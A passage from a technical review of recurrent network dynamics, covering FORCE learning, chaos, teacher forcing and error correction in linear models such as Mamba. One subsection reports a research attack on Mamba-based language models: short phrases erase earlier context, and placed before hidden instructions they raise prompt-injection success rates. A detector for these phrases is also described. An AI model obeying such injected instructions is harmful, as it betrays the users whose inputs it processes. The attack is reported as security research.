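The time constant τ, often 10 milliseconds, sets how fast a unit's activity decays if nothing sustains it. The weights W have mean zero and standard deviation g/√K, where K is the number of connections each unit receives. If g is below 1, the connections can't make up for the decay, and the activity dies out. If g is above 1, small activity grows until tanh flattens and stops the growth, but the units keep raising and lowering one another's activity, so the network never settles.

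This activity is useful because the units fluctuate differently. Their combined activity at 1.3 seconds differs from that at 1.4 seconds, so a weighted sum of the units can produce a pulse at a chosen moment or the movements of a pen. But a chaotic network won't repeat its activity on the next run. In ten networks of 800 units with g = 1.8, Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano measured an average largest Lyapunov exponent of 7.1 per second. At that rate, a tiny deviation grows about 1,200-fold in one second and 1.5-million-fold in two.

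### FORCE learning

Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, trained such networks by changing only the output weights w. The output z = wᵀr, where r lists the units' activities, feeds back into the network through fixed random connections u. *full-FORCE* notes that this feedback is equivalent to adding the matrix uwᵀ to the recurrent weights. Training the output also changes how the units affect one another, but only in a very restricted way.

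The feedback makes training difficult, because a change in w that improves the output now may disturb the network and make the output worse a moment later. Herbert Jaeger and Harald Haas had avoided this problem in 2004 by feeding back the target f instead of the output during training, which is a form of teacher forcing. Sussillo and Abbott fed back the actual output but corrected w so quickly that the error was small from the beginning. They called the method FORCE learning, for "first-order reduced and controlled error". Each update computes the error and corrects the weights:

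e = wᵀr − f

w ← w − e P r

The matrix P estimates the inverse of the correlations among the units, which gives each direction in the state space its own learning rate. It starts as the identity matrix divided by a constant c. If w starts at zero, the error after the first update is c/(c + rᵀr) times the size of the target. With 1,000 units, rᵀr might be 500, so c = 1 leaves an error of about 0.2%. Later updates keep the error small while w settles, and training ends when a fixed w can produce the target. One network learned a triangle wave in only four cycles, and the same kind of network learned sine waves with periods from 60 milliseconds to 8 seconds.

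The small errors were essential. Sussillo and Abbott tested this by feeding back γf + (1 − γ)z during training, a mixture of the target f and the network's own output z. Most runs gave a stable network only if γ was below 0.15. After training with γ = 1, where the network receives only the target, the output typically matched the target briefly and then drifted away. Adding noise to the feedback made about half of these runs stable, but with larger errors than FORCE learning.

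This is some of the best evidence that a network must be trained to return to its path. The researchers varied only the mix of true and self-generated history that the network received, and the two histories differed very little. The network had to be exposed to its own errors, but small errors were enough.

A network that fits a pattern well may still not return to it after a perturbation. For a pattern made of four sine waves, the eight main directions of the network's activity were enough to reproduce the output accurately, but training set the output weights along about 50 directions to the same values in every run. Sussillo and Abbott attribute the constraints on the additional directions to stability. In Saqib and Padoan's small reservoir, the slope off the plane had no effect on the fit but determined whether the prediction diverged.

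Initial chaos also helped learning. As g rose, the same pattern took fewer cycles to learn and the final error fell. Learning failed when g was below 0.75. It also failed above 1.56, where the feedback could no longer suppress the chaos during training. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* also reports failure when the recurrent connections are too strong, including in networks whose units communicate by brief spikes.

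### Training a network to repeat its own activity

In 2013, Laje and Buonomano trained the connections inside the network. A target output specifies where the pen should be but not what each of 800 units should do, so they took those targets from the network's own activity:

1. They gave an untrained chaotic network a 50-millisecond input pulse, without noise, and recorded the activity of every unit afterwards. They called this recording the innate trajectory.
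2. They ran the network again from random starting states, with noise and the same pulse. At each update they compared the trainable units with their recordings and adjusted the incoming weights, using a rule based on FORCE learning. They usually repeated this 20 to 30 times.
3. They then fixed the recurrent weights and trained the output weights to produce the desired pattern.
4. Finally, they tested the network with new noise and perturbed it partway through.

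The second step trains the network to return to the recorded path after the noise pushes its state off it. Each unit's target is still its recorded activity at that moment, so training makes many nearby states lead back to the same path. DAgger uses a similar idea, but an expert supplies the targets instead of a recording.

A network can always produce a target taken from its own activity. When Laje and Buonomano instead used a recording from a different network as the target, training did not work within 30 repetitions. Networks may not be limited to targets from their own activity, since *Learning recurrent dynamics in spiking networks* reports that spiking networks can learn a vast range of target patterns. However, its criterion for success was matching the targets, which is easier than recovering from a perturbation.

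### Handwriting, timing and noise

In the best-known demonstration, Laje and Buonomano trained one network on two innate trajectories, each started by its own pulse. Two outputs set the horizontal and vertical position of a pen. One pulse made the network write "chaos" and the other "neuron". After 300 milliseconds, an extra input connected to every unit delivered a 10-millisecond pulse, a tenth as strong as the one that started the word. This disturbance visibly distorted the writing, which then returned to the intended shape over a few hundred milliseconds. Buonomano Lab's *Dynamic Attractor Computing* shows the network completing both words after such a perturbation.

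In the timing test, the network had to stay quiet after the starting pulse and then respond once after a set delay. A network of 800 units learned a delay of 5 seconds, 500 times the time constant of its units, but not 6 seconds. On average, the longest delay learned was about five times as long as with two alternative methods. One trained only the output weights and used feedback. The other trained the connections of as many recurrent units, but gave every unit the output's error instead of its own target. The longer delays therefore came from the individual targets, not the number of trainable weights.

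To measure tolerance of noise, Laje and Buonomano added fresh random input to every unit throughout the run. The networks reproduced a two-second path almost perfectly when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1, but not when it was 1.0. These values correspond to 0.7% and 7% of the total strength of a unit's incoming connections. More training under stronger noise improved tolerance. After 500 repetitions, a more densely connected network could still time a response at one second with noise of 1.5.

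Vitay (2016), in *[Re] Robust timing and motor patterns by taming chaos*, wrote an independent version of the model in Python. It reproduced the recovery after a pulse, the handwriting and the decline in timing performance as the delay grew, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the original results.

### Stable only along the trained path

Training does not make the whole network stable. Laje and Buonomano trained ten networks on the two-second path that followed one input, then measured how fast small deviations grew after that input and after a different input.

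| Path | Largest exponent before training (per second) | After training (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained input, first two seconds | 7.12 | 0.05 |
| Untrained input, first two seconds | 7.29 | 3.05 |
| Trained input, after eight seconds | Not given | 2.75 |
| Untrained input, after eight seconds | Not given | 2.27 |

The same weights thus gave a stable path after one input and a chaotic one after the other. Training slowed the growth of deviations on the untrained path, but they still grew at an exponential rate of 3.05 per second, or about 450-fold in two seconds. After the trained period ended, eight of the ten networks became chaotic again and two settled into cycles. Laje and Buonomano call the trained path a "dynamic attractor", but their other description, a stable channel leading to the chaotic attractor, is more exact because nearby states converge on the path for only a few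 seconds before it ends.

One might expect a clearly negative exponent on the trained path. But position along the path is a neutral direction, as it is in a steady oscillation, so a continuous-time path that does not end at a fixed point always has an exponent of zero. If the path is stable, this is the largest one. (In one of the ten networks, small deviations still grew after training.)

A perturbed network can therefore finish the word correctly but slightly early or late. In a test with five responses 250 milliseconds apart, the variance of the response times grew roughly as the square of the elapsed time. The typical error therefore grew roughly in proportion to elapsed time, faster than the square-root growth expected from independent errors. Different noise levels gave different patterns, so the square law isn't a fixed property of the method.

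Stability also depends on the exact pattern of connections. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, the network lost its stable path, although the distribution of weights was the same. They could not explain from the weights alone why some paths are stable and others are not.

### Robustness against flexible timing

Returning to a learned path is less helpful when the path needs to change. A tennis player may want to speed up one part of a serve and leave the rest alone. Pehlevan, Ali and Ölveczky (2018), in *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics*, studied this kind of change in zebra finches, which sing very regular songs. They played an unpleasant burst of noise whenever a chosen part of the song was too short or, in other tests, too long. In 18 birds, the length of the chosen part changed by an average of 2.9 milliseconds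 a day, with no significant change in the other parts.

For a network to do the same, a change in its weights that lengthens one interval must leave the others alone. Let Iₐ and I_b be the lengths of two intervals. Pehlevan and colleagues calculate

M_ab = Σ (∂Iₐ/∂W)(∂I_b/∂W)

where the sum runs over all the connections. If learning follows the gradient to lengthen interval a, interval b changes by M_ab/Mₐₐ for each millisecond added to a. Suppose there are only two weights, interval a has the gradient (1, 0), and interval b has the gradient (0.5, 1). Then M_ab is 0.5 and Mₐₐ is 1, so lengthening a by 10 milliseconds lengthens b by 5. The intervals can change independently only if their gradients are perpendicular.

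Pehlevan and colleagues used FORCE learning to train networks of 500 units to produce ten peaks 50 milliseconds apart, and varied the feedback strength. They found a trade-off between keeping the timing intact after a perturbing pulse and changing one interval without affecting the others. They concluded that random recurrent networks don't generally meet the condition for flexible timing, though some versions come close. Feedforward chains, in which each group of units activates the next, meet it better because each group is active at only one point in the sequence.

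Changing the speed of a whole pattern is a different problem from adjusting one interval within it, so a network that handles overall changes in tempo well might still adjust single intervals poorly. Goudar and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to recognize spoken digits and then write them. Its stable paths allowed it to identify the same digit at different speeds.

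### When the target itself is chaotic

Unlike handwriting, a faithful copy of a chaotic system has no correct path to return to, as Lu and colleagues' Lorenz forecasts showed. It can't recover in the strict sense, but it can return to the attractor and continue to behave like the original system.

Sussillo and Abbott trained a network to reproduce one variable of the Lorenz system. Its output followed the target for a while, then separated from it but still looked like output from the Lorenz system. Even a perfect copy would separate from the target after a small initial error. The system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 15 units. A useful test therefore compares long-run behavior, such as the shape of the attractor and the strength of different frequencies in the output.

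Such a network is inherently hard to train by gradient descent. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that gradients stay bounded if a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle. If the network has a chaotic attractor, the gradients diverge as the sequence gets longer, for almost every trajectory that leads to it. The proof covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units and piecewise-linear networks.

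The same product of Jacobians that makes gradients vanish when a network stores a bit grows when the network's dynamics are chaotic, so the gradients explode. If each step stretches a deviation by a factor of 1.25, the product after 100 steps is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that a better architecture can't solve this problem, because a design that rules out exploding gradients also rules out chaos. Clipping a gradient limits its length, but the most strongly amplified terms still dominate its direction.

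### Sparse and generalized teacher forcing

The remedy is to change how the network runs during training and leave it free to be chaotic afterwards. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose sparse teacher forcing, which occasionally replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data. The replacement doesn't depend on the earlier state, so it interrupts the product of Jacobians. If each step stretches deviations by 1.25, replacing the state every 3 steps limits the product to about 2, and replacing it every 10 steps limits it to about 9. Longer gaps let the network learn slower patterns, but the gradient can also grow more. The method uses the system's Lyapunov exponent to set the gap, so the exponent must be known or estimated.

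Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, make a smaller correction at every step. They mix a share a of the state inferred from the data, h\*, into the network's own state before applying the update rule:

h̃ₜ = (1 − a)hₜ + a h\*ₜ

hₜ₊₁ = f(h̃ₜ)

Kenji Doya had suggested such a mixture in 1992, because networks trained with ordinary teacher forcing were often unstable. Hess and colleagues worked out how large a must be. Only the share 1 − a of the new state depends on the network's previous state, so each Jacobian in the product shrinks by that factor. If σ is the most that f can stretch any deviation in one step, then

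a = 1 − 1/σ

ensures that (1 − a)σ = 1, and the product can't grow. For σ = 1.25, this gives a = 0.2. The table shows what happens with other values if every step stretches the same deviation by 1.25.

| Share of the inferred state, a | Growth per step in training | Growth over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 5 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 130,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.0000016 |
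| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee keeps gradients from exploding but not from vanishing, because the formula uses the largest possible stretch and a typical step may stretch a deviation much less. If most steps stretch a deviation by 1.1, the factor in training is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and after 100 steps only about three millionths of the gradient remains. A value of a that is safe at every step may therefore make long dependencies hard to learn.

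The mixing in generalized teacher forcing stops when training ends. With σ = 1.25 and a = 0.2, deviations can't grow during training, but afterwards the network can stretch them by a factor of 1.25 per step. The method therefore stabilizes training without making the trained network contract.

Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling has less force here because his example depended on randomness. Even a perfect network's sample could differ from the true symbol. In a deterministic system without measurement noise, a perfect network that starts from the correct state produces the same states as the data. Mixing its states with the data then changes nothing and the error is zero, so the correct network is still an optimum.

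Hess and colleagues report that their method reconstructed several systems better than existing methods did, with the largest advantage on real-world data. Their networks needed no more state variables than the systems they copied. The quantum reservoir in *To predict or to persist* (2026) also ran partly on its own output during training, but that study fitted only a readout, so it doesn't test the formula for a.

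### When a stronger attractor makes a robot worse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Attractor Networks*, tested several ways of strengthening the pull toward a path in a robot controller, and all of them lowered the controller's success rate.

The controller turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions into a short series of movements. It represents the current behavior by a vector z of 64 numbers, which follows

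dz/dt = −∇U(z, c) + b(z, c)

where c is the context from the images and the instruction. U is a learned landscape, and its gradient term moves z downhill toward the bottom of a valley. The term b is a learned drift that can make some transitions easier than others. The valleys are meant to represent different behaviors. A change in c can remove a valley and let z move to another one.

A "ghost attractor" is the slow region that remains where an attractor has just disappeared. Near this region, the motion in one direction follows dz/dt = μ + z², where μ measures how far the context is past the value at which the attractor disappears. Crossing the region takes about π/√μ units of time, or 31 units for μ = 0.01 and 314 for μ = 0.0001. The tanh unit with weight 2 showed the same delay when a constant input was just strong enough to remove its upper attractor.

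Wang and colleagues tested the controller 20 times on each of ten simulated tabletop tasks. They compared the original with two versions trained with an extra loss and two with a different landscape. Contraction is the reduction in distance per calculation step, and offline error is how far the controller's predictions are from recorded movements.

| Version | Contraction per step | Offline error | Success in closed loop |
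|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 0.0094 | 81.5% |
| Extra loss that separates tasks | About 40% | 0.0094 | 74.5% |
| Extra loss that pulls states toward the attractor | 85% | 0.0087 | 65.5% |
| Attractor in only 16 of the 64 dimensions | 97% | 0.0073 | 77.5% |
| Steeper, fixed form of landscape | 33% | 0.0073 | 72.5% |

The extra pull more than doubled the contraction but lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points. With 200 attempts per version, chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Contraction alone can't explain it either, because the version that left 48 dimensions free of the attractor had 97% contraction, and its success rate fell by only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

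A more likely explanation is that the extra pull removed differences the robot needed. Wang and colleagues found that it mixed states from different tasks, because several tasks share the same phase of movement. Reaching for a cup may look like reaching for a book, but the next movements differ. Separating the tasks more strongly didn't help either, so distinct clusters aren't enough for good control.

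A designer relying on offline error would have made the wrong choice, since none of the four altered versions had a higher error than the original. The mismatch between offline error and success rate was even larger for a simpler feedforward controller. Giving it information about the current phase of the task lowered its offline error from 0.011 to 0.008 but cut its success rate from 68% to 24.5%.

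These results don't establish a general limit on how strong an attractor should be. The contraction happens over a few calculation steps while the controller chooses its next movements. In the versions compared here, z then restarts from the robot's joint positions, so the percentages don't measure how fast a recurrent network returns to its path over time. Wang and colleagues also built a version that carries z forward, and report that attractor constraints worsened its performance too. The original's 81.5% comes from a single training run, and none of the tests used a physical robot.

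In the closest thing to a recovery test, the robot received the wrong instruction for the first 50, 100 or 150 steps and then the correct one. On one pair of tasks, the original controller succeeded in 30%, 5% and 25% of attempts, respectively, while the version that carried z forward succeeded in 30%, 15% and 30%. On another pair, both versions succeeded in at least 85% of attempts. Recovery evidently depended heavily on the task, so even for this robot, one success rate can't show how strong the attractor should be.

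## Whether linear state updates can correct errors without forgetting

The tanh unit with weight 2 can store a bit and still correct small errors in it, because its slope depends on the state. Deviations shrink near ±0.957 and grow near 0. Mamba and many other recent recurrent models lack this variation. For a given input, their update is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the matrix Aₜ and the shift bₜ depend on the input but not on the state. The Jacobian is therefore Aₜ everywhere in the state space, and an error in the state follows the same rule as a difference between two memories. (Mathematicians call such an update affine, but machine learning researchers usually call it linear.)

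### Why designers make the update linear

Linear updates make training fast, because two of them in a row collapse into one:

h₂ = A₂(A₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

For example, halving a number and adding 1, then halving the result and adding 2, is the same as dividing by 4 and adding 2.5. One processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and the two results can be combined in the same way. A sequence of 1,024 steps therefore takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024. This is called a parallel scan, and an appendix to *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) works through a four-step example. *Mamba* (2023) applied it to updates that change with the input. A scan can't run a tanh network directly, because two tanh steps don't combine into a single tanh step.

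Combining steps also requires multiplying matrices. With 1,000 state variables, multiplying two full matrices takes about a billion multiplications, while multiplying two diagonal matrices takes 1,000. This is why Mamba's matrices are diagonal. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) say in *ParaRNN* that designers accept linear updates out of "necessity rather than choice".

Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, also has a linear update. Its state is a matrix, and each token adds the product of two vectors, a key and a value. A later query retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. In the basic version nothing decays, so the state is a running total of these products.

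### Why a linear update can't pull a symbol back

Suppose three cups hold three different objects and someone keeps swapping them. A network that tracks the objects needs a distinct state for each of their six possible orders. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a linear network that tracks the order exactly can't correct errors that move it from one of these states toward another.

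Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the states that represent the symbols. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every symbol unchanged, such as the same swap twice. The updates along it collapse into a single one, F(h) = Ah + b. An exact network must return every symbol's state to itself, so for any two symbols i and j

Acᵢ + b = cᵢ and Acⱼ + b = cⱼ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

A(cᵢ − cⱼ) = cᵢ − cⱼ

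A thus leaves every difference between two symbols' states unchanged, and also every combination of such differences. If δ is an error in one of these directions, then

F(cᵢ + δ) − cᵢ = Aδ = δ

and the error is exactly as large after the sequence as before it. Errors in other directions can shrink, but those don't make one symbol look like another. Chung and colleagues extend the proof to networks that use several states for one symbol, provided that the average states of different symbols are distinct.

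The same problem arises when the symbols' states move. If the inputs move each cᵢ to a new state cᵢ′, the same subtraction gives A(cᵢ − cⱼ) = cᵢ′ − cⱼ′. An error that covers a tenth of the distance from one symbol's state to another's will still cover a tenth of the new distance after the update. A linear update can therefore shrink this error only by bringing the two states closer together in the same proportion.

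Parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, is the simplest example. A linear unit can represent even as +1 and odd as −1, and multiply its state by −1 whenever a 1 arrives. If noise pushes the state from +1 to +1.1, each later 1 in the input flips it between +1.1 and −1.1, so the error changes sign but never gets smaller.

The update hₜ = tanh(±2hₜ₋₁), with the minus sign when the input is a one, also tracks parity, but it corrects errors. It represents even and odd parity by states near ±0.957. If noise lowers the state from 0.957 to 0.857, the error shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.02 after one step and 0.0035 after two. The clusters that formed in tanh networks trained on regular languages were stable for the same reason.

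### How long an uncorrected network lasts

A network that can't correct errors may still track symbols for a long time. Training gives it only an approximation of the exact update, so each pass through a state-preserving sequence adds a small error ηⱼ in the directions that separate the symbols. Nothing removes these errors, so after t passes the total is

e(t) = e(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁

Chung and colleagues estimate when the network fails by comparing two distances, both measured after the readout. R is the average distance between a state and the center of its own symbol's states, and M is the smallest distance between two centers. A decoder that picks the nearest center will correctly decode a state at the average distance as long as R/M is below 0.5.

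Suppose that the errors push the state by an average of d per step in a consistent direction. R then grows to about td, and R/M reaches a threshold τ after

T ≈ τM/d

steps. With τ = 0.5, a separation of 2 and a drift of 0.005 per step, this gives 0.5 × 2 / 0.005 = 200 steps. Halving the drift doubles the time.

Independent random errors of the same size would take about 40,000 steps to do this, so a small bias matters far more than unbiased noise.

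Adding symbols usually reduces the error a network can tolerate. If k symbols are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbors are 2 sin(π/k) apart. That distance is 2 for parity and 1 for counting modulo 6, so drift that causes failure after 200 steps in parity would cause it after 100 steps in counting modulo 6. Parity is a weak test of error correction because an error can flip back and forth for a long time without crossing the midpoint between the two symbols.

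### Training to length 60 and testing to 1,000

Chung and colleagues trained eleven linear designs and two nonlinear ones on three tasks: parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects. Training sequences had at most 60 steps. They then tested sequences of 100 to 1,000 steps and recorded the longest length at which accuracy was still at least 90%. The table gives the results for most of the designs, with one layer and with two. A dash means the network never mastered the training lengths.

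| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM (rotates the state) | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba (can flip signs) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Token-gated (gates depend on input only) | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
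| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 steps in every test. Seven linear designs also did so on parity: the five in the table and two relatives of Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2. On the harder tasks, the two-layer token-gated network was the only linear one to reach 1,000 steps, and only when tracking the order of three objects. No linear network got beyond 400 steps when counting modulo 6.

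The dashes are poor evidence for the theorem. Mamba's decay factors are always positive, for example, so one layer can't flip a sign and therefore can't represent parity. Networks that learned the task but failed on longer sequences, such as Gated DeltaProduct, are better evidence. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment on tracking the order of three objects. After training on 128 steps, Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to 256 steps and then got worse, although in theory it can represent the task. A gated recurrent unit and the paper's own nonlinear design stayed at or above 99.5% up to 512 steps.

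### Adding noise to the state

Chung and colleagues also tested recovery directly, using one-layer networks whose task was to track the order of three objects. They ran two copies of each network on the same inputs, added a little random noise to the state of one copy at step 20, and measured the distance between the copies' states.

| Network | Step measured | Error relative to the injected noise |
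|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated | 500 | 400 billion |
| tanh | 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| State-gated | 1,000 | 0.00004 |

In the nonlinear networks, most of the error disappeared within tens of steps. The three versions of Mamba reduced it more slowly, by decaying the whole state, which shrinks the differences between stored symbols at the same rate as the error. New inputs can't restore these differences unless they indicate which symbol is current.

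The token-gated network's errors grew by about 6% per step, yet it tracked the order correctly for 500 steps. The distances between its symbols grew too, so the errors stayed fairly small in proportion. Its Lyapunov exponent would suggest rapid failure, so the growth of a deviation is a poor guide to whether a network will fail unless one also knows how far apart the memories are.

The ratio between R and M was a better guide. It stayed below 0.5 in the nonlinear networks. In Mamba and Mamba-3, which had not learned the task, it was above 0.5 from the start, while in Negative Mamba and the token-gated network it started lower and rose. Across 107 linear runs, the logarithm of the step at which the ratio crossed 0.5 had a correlation of 0.87 with the logarithm of the longest length the network passed.

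This is strong evidence that the networks fail when the groups of states for different symbols begin to overlap. It is weaker evidence for the drift formula, because Chung and colleagues measured the crossing during the run instead of predicting it from the drift, which they say they can't recover from a trained network. Overlapping groups would cause errors even if something other than steady drift had spread them out. The networks also lasted longer than the threshold of 0.5 implies, with a median ratio of 0.97 at the longest length they passed.

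The theorem assumes an exact network with stable states for its symbols, whereas trained networks are only approximate. All the experiments use finite groups, in which every operation can be undone, and leave out tasks such as running real code or following a chess game. The main results come from the best of 81 runs for each design, task and depth. When the best settings were repeated with three random seeds, the nonlinear networks reached 1,000 steps every time, but the two-layer token-gated network, which had reached 1,000 in its best run on three objects, averaged 467.

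One-layer networks tracking the order of three objects reached 1,000 steps when their nonlinear function was tanh, ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), maximum, minimum or a sorting operation. Networks whose only nonlinear function rescaled the whole state to a standard size failed to learn the task. Chung and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that rescaling changes all the relevant directions in nearly the same way, so it can't pull a state toward one particular symbol.

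### Inputs that reveal the answer

The theorem covers inputs that specify how to change the symbol but not what it currently is. If an input reveals the current symbol, a linear network can correct an error by multiplying the old state by zero and writing the right value.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied inputs of this kind. Their texts are records of Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. They used DeltaNet, a linear model with the matrix

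A = I − βkkᵀ

where k is a vector of length 1. The matrix changes only the component of the state along k. With β = 1 it erases that component, and with β = 2 it reverses it. If k = (1, −1)/√2, for example, a reversal swaps two numbers in the state, which is just what a shuffle needs. The reversal also keeps an error at its original size.

Siems and colleagues trained a version with 280 million parameters on up to 64 commands, with at most 8 commands between print statements. In all five runs, it still tracked the variables with 128 commands and 16 between print statements. Neither a version without reversals nor a transformer could do this. One of the network's many heads did the tracking. Removing that head's ability to reverse components sharply reduced accuracy, but removing it from any other head in the same layer made no difference.

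Linear models can therefore track symbols well over moderate lengths, especially if the text sometimes reveals part of the answer. A model that generates text could provide this information itself by writing down its current answer, because choosing a word rounds off small errors in the state. But a wrong word would reset the state to the wrong symbol.

Real programs are harder, because a reader often can't tell what a command did. A line may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The network must then store a probability for each possibility, and a later print statement rules some of them out. The network must divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and that division isn't a linear operation.

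Siems and colleagues give an example with three possibilities. At first the second and third each have probability 0.5. In each round, half of their probability moves to the first possibility, and then the text rules the first one out. After rescaling, the correct probabilities for the second and third each return to 0.5. A linear update can't rescale, so it stores 0.25 for each, then 0.125, and after about 150 rounds single-precision arithmetic rounds both to zero. The output layer could rescale the numbers before then, but it can't recover the probabilities from zeros. They found similar problems with another natural way to store the probabilities, but did not prove that every way fails.

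### When an input erases the memory

Mamba's decay depends on the input, so the network can keep information for a long time and still discard it when a new topic begins. However, an attacker may supply the input that makes it forget. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that certain short phrases make Mamba-based models lose information from earlier in the text.

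If several inputs in a row have small decay factors, the earlier contents of the state shrink geometrically, and the new inputs soon dominate. A factor of 0.3 leaves less than 0.1% of the old state after six tokens. A layer that reads each token only once can't recover the lost information, even after training with state passing. This contraction removes past errors from the state, but it also removes information the layer needs.

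The benchmark gives a model a scientific abstract followed by six others, then asks true-or-false questions about the first. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the results below, just before the questions, every text also included a reminder to focus on the relevant abstract.

| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Range with seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Linear recurrent | 0.28 | 0.08–0.28 |
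| Mamba-2 | Linear recurrent | 0.12 | 0.06–0.27 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.06 | 0.00–0.22 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Jamba, 52 billion | Hybrid | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.89 | 0.68–1.00 |

Without the reminder, Mamba's score fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.09. Five of the seven phrases lowered its accuracy by a statistically significant 5 to 8 percentage points. The drop is small in absolute terms, but Mamba answered only about 62% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. These phrases affected Mamba-2 less, although a targeted search found others that lowered its accuracy to chance.

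Pythia had the same size and training data as Mamba but scored too low for a drop to be visible. SmolLM3 scored high enough to show a drop and didn't show one, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions. No comparable instruction-trained Mamba was available, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The explanation is still plausible, because the researchers confirmed that short inputs could make the first layer's state almost independent of the preceding text.

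The seven phrases hardly affected Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention. The researchers also added similar phrases before hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The attack's success rate rose from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but fell from 27% to 17% for one with 70 billion. Jamba was the most vulnerable of the three, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to its recurrent layers alone. The team later used unusual activity inside Mamba to detect such phrases. In résumé screening, the detector reached an F1 score of 99.3%, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

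### Training nonlinear networks in parallel

If the update must depend on the state, designers need another way to train quickly. Gonzalez and colleagues analyzed one option, a parallel method that repeatedly corrects a guess at the whole trajectory. The method needs several corrections for a nonlinear network, compared with only one for a linear network.

Danieli and colleagues used this method to train nonlinear networks with about 7 billion parameters. They simplified the gated recurrent unit and the LSTM so that each unit's update depends only on its own past, and used other layers to mix the units. Three corrections were enough in every case, and the parallel computation was up to 665 times faster than going step by step. The models' perplexities were 9.19 and 9.16, better than a transformer's 9.55 but worse than Mamba-2's 8.62, so old nonlinear designs can compete at this scale.

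In a parity test with a single layer, both nonlinear networks scored 100%, while Mamba-2 scored 51% and the transformer 53%, close to guessing. The nonlinear networks can represent parity, but Mamba-2 cannot because its decay factors are positive. The test does not measure whether the networks correct errors. Even a unit that depends only on its own past can correct errors, as the tanh example shows, but Chung and colleagues' nonlinear networks mixed their units at every step. It remains open whether the simplified designs are equally robust on harder tasks.

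Memory may also slow this method down. Suppose the first guess places a long stretch of the weight-2 unit's trajectory at the wrong attractor. The slope there is 0.17, so the linear approximation passes only a sixth of each correction to the next time step, and each iteration extends the correct part of the trajectory by just a step or two. Starting the guess at 0, where the slope is 2, avoids the problem for this unit, but larger networks may have no equally convenient starting point.

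Gonzalez and colleagues' guarantee of fast computation does not cover such a network, because it assumes that deviations grow or shrink at about the same average rate from every state. In this network, deviations shrink near the attractors and grow near the boundary.

Mishra and colleagues criticize the approach for similar reasons. They point out that nobody knows in advance how many corrections a new design will need, and that keeping the units separate makes the network less expressive. They run the nonlinear part step by step and save time by using very little of it. Their layer has a matrix as its state, H, and updates it by

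Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The term kₜvₜᵀ stores information as linear attention does, which gives the layer a much larger memory than an LSTM with the same number of parameters. The gate fₜ depends only on the input, but tanh makes the update nonlinear in the state.

In a model that already combined linear recurrent layers with attention, replacing just one linear layer with this nonlinear one slowed training by less than 6%. It improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of the linear layers, and raised scores on a benchmark of long texts by up to 8 points. The tests of the larger models did not disturb the state, so these gains don't show that the nonlinear layer repaired errors in it.

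### What attention can restore

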